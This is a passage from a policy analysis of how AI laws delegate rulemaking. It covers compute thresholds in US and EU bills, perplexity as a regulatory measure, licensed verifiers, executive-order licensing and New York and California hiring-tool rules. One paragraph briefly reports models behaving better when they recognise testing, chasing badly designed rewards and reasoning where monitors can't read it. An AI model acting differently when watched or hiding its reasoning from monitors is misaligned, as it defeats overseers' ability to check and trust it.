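| S. 2938, US Senate | 10^26 | The Secretary of Energy proposes and Congress approves | Either direction; can replace the whole definition |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10^26 | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Upwards only |

The cost condition in SB 1047 removes much of what appears to be the broadest freedom given to an agency. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million, and one of 10^25 costs about $14 million. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, nearly all the additional models would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the condition's effect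 was never tested in practice.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the decision with elected legislators. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, so the legislature still gets an agency's information. But the legislature has to find time to act on the recommendations, and the old number stays in force until it does.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would ban the deployment of any model whose developer refused, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill goes further towards delegation by letting the Secretary of Energy write a rule with a completely new definition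 of an advanced system, which could presumably drop computation in favour of test results. But the rule would have no effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

A joint resolution must pass like any new law, and the bill provides no fast track for it. The Secretary's proposal would therefore give Congress detailed information but have no legal force. This fully protects Congress against an agency that wants something else, but it also means that a handful of determined senators could keep an outdated threshold in place. The bill itself was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in the summer of 2026, which shows how slow this route can be. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who joined as a co-sponsor that March, chairs a subcommittee there, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested this might be enough to get the bill considered.

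In the European Union, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, and Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A delegated act is a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a few months. Under S. 2938, by contrast, inaction by elected politicians would block a new threshold.

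The EU figure is also only a presumption. A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. A mistaken number does less damage when officials can correct it for individual models, but this flexibility means developers can't be sure they are outside the rule just by calculating their training compute.

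### The argument for keeping 10^26

Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, as 机器之心 recounts, and used that figure in a bill it drafted and circulated in Congress. The investor David Sacks objected in October that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the prices assumed above, well-funded start-ups as well as giants could afford a run of that size.

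The FRONTIER Act already addresses that objection in another way. A company that crosses the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer, which has to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model. It needs a safety framework and an annual audit only if it has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For the heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier, the amounts rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would be far from meeting either set of thresholds.

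Lowering the compute threshold while keeping the spending tests would bring in more models from the largest companies and add only light duties for small ones. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the spending figures too, to account for inflation among other things. Concern about regulating start-ups is a good reason to allow only increases in the spending figures, but a much weaker reason to allow only increases in the compute threshold.

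A lower compute threshold also doesn't make a bill strict, because the threshold determines only which models the law covers, while other clauses determine what happens to them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is now. On compute thresholds alone, Anthropic's draft would look like the stricter of the two bills.

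### Measuring the model instead of the computation

If computation is becoming outdated as a measure, a legislature could look for a better one. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). A perplexity of five means that, on average, the model is as unsure at each step as if it were choosing between five equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the pretraining loss, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

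Pachocki was proposing commitments between companies, and nobody has put the measure in a bill. But it would have two advantages in a statute. It depends on the result of training, so a stronger model can't stay under the threshold just because its pretraining was more efficient. Developers can also take the measurement before reinforcement learning begins, which would reduce the problem with the superintelligence ban, under which a company might not learn that it had broken the law until its model was finished.

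Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. On Anthropic's index of capability, which combines many tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its o3 scores 149. Yet Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their pretraining losses were roughly the same. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score of only 137. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

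Kaplan picked the few models in that comparison, but others have found the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a line to 19 models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best models with published weights. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, and it too would become outdated, though about half as fast.

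The relation between loss and ability may not be steady either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability test scores hasn't sped up to match. An official who set a loss limit in 2025 based on the relation between loss and test scores would have misjudged what ability that limit implied a year later.

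Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make the number look worse. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a developer could adjust the end of a training run, or train towards a slightly different goal, and report a poorer score for a model that is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be brilliant. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was evasion or just research.

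The objection most relevant to a statute concerns incentives. If the law limits only pretraining, Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase scores. The evidence for this is thin so far. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which might explain its good behaviour. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining may do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

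A limit on perplexity would affect both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with each other, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover have less at stake. They share the worry about gaming, and add that companies would accumulate discoveries they couldn't yet use, which would speed up progress if the limit were lifted. They still think a limit would be better than none, provided a reasonable third party administered it.

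### Why a better measure needs more delegation

A compute threshold is unusual because a legislature can write it into a statute and a company can check it by counting operations. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is harder to fix in this way because it depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, though they score 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's index. Each company measured loss on its own material, which for OpenAI was its private code.

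Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily assemble a common set of text. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer who knew it could train a model on it or arrange for the model to predict it badly, so a legislature can't include it in a public statute. A perplexity limit therefore requires Congress to delegate the choice of text, along with the limit's numerical value and decisions about what counts as cheating.

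Tests of finished models raise the same difficulty and some others. An index of capability accounts for reinforcement learning, and a company can't easily lower its score without selling a worse product or lying. But models eventually get nearly everything right on the index's tests, so someone has to keep replacing the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so a gain of ten points at the bottom of a scale may mean something different from ten at the top. That is a serious problem for claims about the speed of progress. It matters less for a threshold, which only has to separate models above it from models below, unless the statute tells the agency to raise the threshold by, say, five points a year.

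Other proposals measure the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would track how much of its computing power a developer spends on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They believe that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, but someone would first have to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and plenty of safety work also makes models more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Lorica would give AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual scores. A regulator could learn things from these measures that no test of a single model can show, but "how well" people oversee agents is no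 easier to define than "unsafe".

Kaplan proposes combining several measures: loss as an early warning, capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check these measures. The list is a sensible description of what a regulator should look at, but a rule based on it would leave almost everything to the regulator, including what to do when the measures disagree.

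For a law that Congress has to write now, the practical compromise is probably a compute threshold that an agency can raise or lower within limits. The FRONTIER Act would need little redrafting, because it already states the threshold's purpose and its spending tests protect small companies. If its sponsors replaced "increase" with "change" for the compute figure and set outer limits of, say, 10^24 and 10^27, the Under Secretary could respond to two years of sixfold gains but couldn't abolish the rule or extend it to every laboratory in the country. A power like the Commission's to designate a dangerous model below the threshold would cover cases where even a well-chosen number fails. Congress would still have to trust the official who used these powers, and how far it reasonably could depends on who appoints that official and who else has a say.

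## Choosing who writes the rules

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint the under secretary who could raise the bill's thresholds, without the presidential nomination and Senate confirmation required for the department's other under secretaries. Drafters could instead assign rulemaking to a new department, AI developers themselves, or government-licensed private verifiers. Standards bodies also write rules, mostly in Europe. Even without a statute, the White House can act, as it did in 2026.

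The ratings below are rough, and a well-drafted law could improve several of them.

| Who writes the rules | Expertise | Independence from industry | Speed | Public accountability | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing department | Some, but hard to keep | Moderate | A year or more per rule | Strong | Rules last, but a new government can amend them |
| New department | None at first | Potentially strong | Slowest to start | Strong | Hard to abolish, easy to starve of money |
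| Developers | The most | None | Fastest | Weak unless the law forces disclosure | A company can rewrite its own rules |
| Licensed verifiers | Good if they can pay for it | Depends on who pays them | Fast once licensed | Indirect, through the licensing office | Depends on a handful of firms staying in business |
| White House | Borrowed from the security agencies | Varies with the president | Days | Weakest, especially in secret | Until the president changes course |

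### An office in one line

The bill before the US House of Representatives creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions and gives that official most of the work of implementing it. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, a licensing system for private verifiers, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new report. The office would also have to open confidential channels for incident reports and review every report a developer sent. The regulations would have to go through notice and comment, which often takes US agencies more than a year even when they already have staff.

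The FRONTIER Act would give its new office no budget, no special hiring power and no authority to pay above the federal scale. The only fees it allows would cover the cost of registering large developers. In June 2026 the same sponsors had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that gave similar duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already exists inside the Commerce Department. That draft also gave CAISI $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts more. Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced four weeks later, does not mention CAISI.

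The sponsors may plan to add money and staff as the bill moves through committee, but one of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, has been asking for more content. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

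A weak office would matter more under this bill than under most, because the bill's heaviest duty can't begin until the office acts. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment, whether or not the regulations were ready. The very largest would also have to hire a private verifier, but only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the law could therefore suspend its strictest requirement by leaving the Under Secretary's post empty. California could not impose its own requirement in the meantime, because the bill's ban on new state obligations for developers would apply even if no verifier were ever licensed.

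There is still a decent case for Commerce, which already has lawyers, technical staff and rulemaking procedures. Notice and comment also produces a public record that opponents can use in court. The bill keeps the most political decision, suspending a model in an emergency, away from the technical office. Only the Secretary could do this, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing the Under Secretary's agreement, so whether the arrangement is a strength depends a good deal on who is Secretary.

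### A department built from nothing

Sanders and Casar propose a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would not have the job of promoting American business, as the Commerce Department does, and Congress could write its hiring rules with AI specialists in mind.

New agencies start slowly, though, and continue to face opposition. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, although Congress had not repealed the law that set it up.

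The effect of a slow start depends on what the law requires in the meantime. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, advanced AI development would stop until the department was ready, so developers would have a strong reason to want it staffed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not face private verification until the licensing office was working, so they would have a reason to want it delayed. A drafter who expects industry to have influence in Congress might prefer the first arrangement even if they thought the pause was too harsh.

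Neither bill has much time left before Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to write AI safety standards. But a new department would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Congress is unlikely to create one before 2029.

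### Developers writing their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that a legislature that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it.

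In the invented law on unsafe AI, this would mean letting each company set its own limit on how much a model may help a novice. One company could choose ten points and another thirty, and each would break the law only by exceeding its own limit. A company could also avoid giving a number, because an official can show that it broke a promise to stop at ten points, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is nearly impossible to break. A law that punishes companies for departing from their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones.

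According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. So during implementation, the state takes back some of the rulemaking that SB 53 appears to give to companies. The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. California will need fuller reporting of serious incidents, a plan for AI that automates AI research, and more people who can evaluate models. People with that expertise are scarce enough that the report's own writers have been in demand. One has since joined Anthropic, and another California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the incident reports.

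New York and Illinois have followed California's model with changes. New York's RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which appears to have some power to issue regulations. If the office used that power to prescribe what a framework must contain, companies would have less freedom in New York than SB 53 gives them in California. Illinois's law, SB 315, adds outside audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* calls the law's main distinguishing feature.

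The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep test procedures out of statutes, but a less convincing reason to let companies decide how much risk to accept, because the public's tolerance for deaths doesn't change with each new model.

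An audit doesn't necessarily solve this. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would check each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own framework. A company that set a ceiling of thirty points and stayed below it would pass. The private verifiers would be responsible for judging whether thirty is too high.

### How a verifier would get and lose its licence

Under H.R. 9925, an organisation applying for a licence as an independent verification organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out which benchmarks and methods the applicant intended to use, how it would prescribe corrections and check them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate.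 Expert panels could advise on the decision.

The Under Secretary would judge adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test contains no numbers, so the verifier's plan would have to supply them. A private organisation would propose something like the ten-point ceiling, and a government official would accept or reject it. Two verifiers could get licences with different ceilings.

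A developer above the bill's highest revenue and spending thresholds would then have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer final version. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether the fixes were good enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

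The verifier could not stop a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order. For less urgent faults, the bill penalises a developer that fails to respond to the recommendations but sets no penalty for one that responds and then doesn't carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations could close that gap, since they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

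The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number and independence of verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if the verifier departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

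Losing the licence is almost the only penalty a verifier would face. The bill sets no fine for verifiers, and it protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the suit is over a death or serious injury and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster would bankrupt them. But with this protection, keeping verifiers honest depends almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

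### When the company picks and pays its assessor

The bill forbids a developer from making payment for the annual audit depend on the result, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It has no equivalent rule for verifiers, whose work is more important. Developers would "retain" a verifier, which in practice means choosing and paying one, and the Under Secretary would have to write the conflict-of-interest rules.

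A ban on payment by results wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since the developer could still hire a different verifier the next year. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $20 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client. The report then costs the verifier $6 million in expected annual income. A lenient report puts its licence at risk, and with it the full $40 million. If the verifier cared only about money, it would write the lenient report if it thought the chance of losing its licence was below 15%. These figures are invented, but probably fewer than ten companies would have to hire a verifier, so losing any one client would hurt a verifier's income.

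Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt the following year after its accounts proved misleading. A verifier of AI models would be harder to catch, because its mistakes might never be noticed; a model can be dangerously helpful to novices for years before any of them tries to build a weapon.

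The revocation rule creates the opposite incentive, to name as many faults as possible, because a verifier keeps its licence if it named the fault that later mattered. A report with sixty minor recommendations and a favourable overall verdict would protect the licence without upsetting the client, but the Under Secretary would learn very little from it.

If licensed verifiers use different ceilings, a developer could also hire one whose ceiling its model already meets. If the country had only two or three verifiers, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one's license, since its clients would struggle to find another. The Under Secretary could reduce these problems by regulation, for instance by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund. The bill's instruction to ensure "adequate independence" from the industry might support such a rule, but a developer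 would challenge it. Congress could avoid that dispute by writing the rule into the statute.

### The White House without a statute

While Congress considered these schemes, the administration began deciding who could use new models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The order directed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. It also directed them to design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

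Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. The administration approved a wider launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. That think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it was not in a good position to refuse after just watching a competitor lose its customers.

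The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces give one critic's view, although the framework's absence from the public record is a fact.

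Speed is the obvious advantage. OpenAI got permission for a full release 12 days after its limited one, while the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the first regulations. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Some secrecy also makes sense, since publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train their models for it and show attackers what to attempt.

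The case for classifying the tests doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether their models are subject to review. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical in which officials, with no published rules, give one party's campaign early access to a new model and refuse the other's, and neither voters nor the losing campaign find out. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a more ordinary problem, the great uncertainty companies face when the White House intervenes case by case.

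The legal basis is also weak. According to Just Security, the order invokes no statutory authority, so it could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing, and courts would quickly block an attempt. But if a company agrees to a request, there is nothing for a court to block. There is also no enacting coalition whose aims outsiders could compare with the results, so they cannot show that the framework has drifted from its original purpose if it becomes stricter or looser, or starts to favour particular companies.

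The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this with a limited power. A provisional emergency order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, give written reasons for a final order, and defend that order in federal court if the developer sued. These orders would become the only way any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies.

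### Matching the decision to the body

A single political official should have the power to halt a particular model in an emergency. When AI agents are already breaking into other companies' systems, notice and comment takes too long. The official could use this power to punish enemies or spare friends, so each order should have an expiry date and written reasons, even though these slow the process a little.

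An existing agency is better suited to setting numbers that need regular revision, such as a compute threshold. It can start sooner than a new department and has to explain its choices in public. It is likely to fail through neglect, because a department with many other jobs can leave this one undone for years without anyone outside noticing. Congress would have more reason to create a new department if it wanted the government to approve every advanced model before release, which is far too much work for one under secretary. But opponents could then cripple the law by withholding the department's funding.

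Developers know best how to test their own systems and which safeguards will hold, and rules on those points written by anyone else would soon be out of date. But developers should not set the limit on acceptable risk, because they profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Left to themselves, they may publish long statements of good intentions without setting a limit.

Private verifiers are well suited to measuring a model against a limit that someone else has set. They can work inside a company for months, which few officials have the time or are paid enough to do, but they are likely to be lenient with a client whose business they need. H.R. 9925 would also have them propose the limit, in a licence application that the bill doesn't require anyone to publish.

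## Rulemaking by a US agency, and two AI laws that went through it

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set the basic steps of notice and comment, which a federal agency could complete in a few months. But presidents, courts and later Congresses have added more steps. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office looked at 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to nearly 14.

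### The federal steps in order

The agency first drafts the rule. Its staff collect studies, estimate costs and talk to experts, many of whom work for developers when the rule concerns AI. No general law requires the agency to record these conversations. Anyone may write in or ask for a meeting, but an outsider may know only that the rule is on the list of planned regulations that the government publishes twice a year.

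The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, then reviews the draft if the rule is significant, which includes any rule likely to have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. Since February 2025 the president has also required this review for independent agencies, most of whose rules were not reviewed before. The office will meet outsiders who ask, and it publishes a log of the meetings. But the draft is still secret, so a lobbyist who learned its contents during drafting can make a much better case than a campaigner who has to guess them.

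The agency then publishes its proposal and reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments. It has to answer the significant ones but doesn't have to treat comments as votes, so one comment with good data can matter more than ten thousand identical emails. After redrafting and usually a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule with its answers. Opponents can then sue, and Congress can overturn the rule by a joint resolution.

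| Stage | Typical time | What outsiders can see | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafting | Months to several years | Often just a title on a list | Send evidence, ask for meetings |
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, sometimes longer | That the review has begun, and who has met the reviewers | Ask for a meeting without seeing the draft |
| Comment period | 30 to 60 days | The full proposal, the reasons and most comments | Comment |
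| Redrafting | Often a year or more | Very little | Ask for meetings, if the agency still holds them |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, sometimes longer | Same as in the earlier review | Ask for a meeting |
| Publication to effective date | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | The final text and the agency's answers | Sue, or lobby Congress to overturn the rule |

Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, already longer than the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline. But the reviewers can work faster, and an agency can sometimes skip the comment period if it shows good cause.

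Suppose the agency in the invented law on unsafe AI hasn't yet decided how far a model may raise novices' test scores. During drafting, developers show the staff that scores vary by six points from chance alone, so a ceiling of five would block harmless models. The argument may well be right, and the staff set the ceiling at ten points. By the time a biosecurity researcher reads the proposal and asks for five, the higher ceiling already has a cost estimate and White House approval. The researcher can still succeed, but has a harder task than the developers did because officials have already chosen a number.

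States and cities use shorter versions of the procedure. A California agency must finish within a year of its formal proposal or start again, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). If the agency changes the text, it must reopen comments for at least 15 days, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Deregulatory Trends Continue*. Lawyers at the state's Office of Administrative Law then have 30 working days to check that the rule is lawful and clear. New York City agencies publish a proposal, hold a hearing and issue a final rule. Neither the city nor the state sends its rules to the White House, but a mayor or governor can still pressure an agency.

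### How New York defined a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection first proposed rules in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the proposal in December and held another hearing in January 2023, according to CIO Dive. It issued the final rule in April, and enforcement began in July.

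The statute covers a tool whose output an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the wording that Gibson Dunn (2023) quotes. In ordinary English, a score that a manager consults before every decision might well "substantially assist" that manager. According to Perkins Coie, the final rule limits the phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the score alone;
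- the employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's decision.

Suppose a hospital is hiring a receptionist. One manager rates each written application, another rates a phone interview, and software scores each applicant, all out of 100. The hospital weights each manager's rating at 35% and the software's score at 30%. The software's score isn't the only criterion and doesn't outweigh any other, so the hospital is outside the law on those two points.

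In practice the software's score could decide who gets the job. Managers tend to give similar marks. If all their ratings fall between 65 and 75, while the software's scores run from 10 to 95, the two managers' ratings together can separate applicants' totals by at most seven points, and the software's scores can separate them by more than 25. An applicant with 75 from both managers and 40 from the software gets a total of 64.5. Another with 65 from both managers and 70 from the software gets 66.5 and wins, although both managers preferred the first.

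An inspector could argue that the software had overruled the managers. The hospital would answer that neither manager had reached a conclusion, since each had only entered a rating. If the hospital is right, it doesn't need an audit or have to tell applicants about the software. Any bias in the software would be just as harmful as at a hospital that gave the software a weight of 40%.

The rule also gives little detail on the audit itself. An auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, but neither the law nor the rule sets a ratio at which the tool fails. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The council thus delegated to the department, which passed much of the work to private auditors.

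### Few audits, and few inspections

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites 19 audits in the law's first six months.

The study can't establish whether the figure of less than 5% reflects mass disobedience, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and one that decides it isn't posts nothing. A visitor to its website can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has arranged its weights like the invented hospital, or doesn't use such software at all. Wright and colleagues named their study after this problem. They also found that nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common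 rule of thumb for fairness in American employment law. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a more direct check covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". A technology vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. It adds that the department had received just two complaints in two years. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

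Few applicants would complain in any case, because they often don't know a tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A law that relies on complaints is hard to enforce if the people it protects learn about a violation only when the violator chooses to tell them.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and inspections that don't wait for a complaint. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described significant gaps, based on the 2025 audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, but it doesn't change the definition of a covered tool.

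### What explains the narrow test in New York

The text of the final rule clearly narrows the law, because it leaves out tools that substantially help a manager but aren't the most heavily weighted criterion. How many employers escaped the law this way is much less certain. The Comptroller's auditors applied the same narrow definition as the city and found 17 times as many possible problems, so some of the law's weakness comes from poor inspection, which a broader definition wouldn't have fixed.

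The September 2022 proposal already contained the three-part test in nearly the same words, so business lobbying during the comment periods can't have produced it, though the second proposal alone drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra. Employers may have asked for the test privately beforehand. The department may also have wanted a test that its inspectors could apply by looking at a list of weights, because the council's word, "substantially," is vague. The public drafts don't show which explanation is right. But the department kept the test through two rounds of criticism, so it is responsible for the result, whoever had the idea.

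### Who would get to opt out in California

California's rules on automated decision-making are better documented because the state's privacy agency published several drafts before formally proposing them. Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters approved in November 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on "access and opt-out rights with respect to businesses’ use of automated decisionmaking technology". As IAPP's *CPPA’s draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* notes, the statute doesn't define that technology, so the agency had to define it.

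The California Privacy Protection Agency invited early comments in February 2023 and released its first draft that November. The *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered any system that uses computation on personal information to make a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking", which might include almost any office software. Under the agency's formal proposal a year later, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the technology had to "substantially facilitate" a decision by serving as a key factor in it. In May 2025 the board changed "facilitate" to "replace", and the rules the state approved in September kept that wording.

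| Version | What the technology must do | Uses a person could opt out of or ask about |
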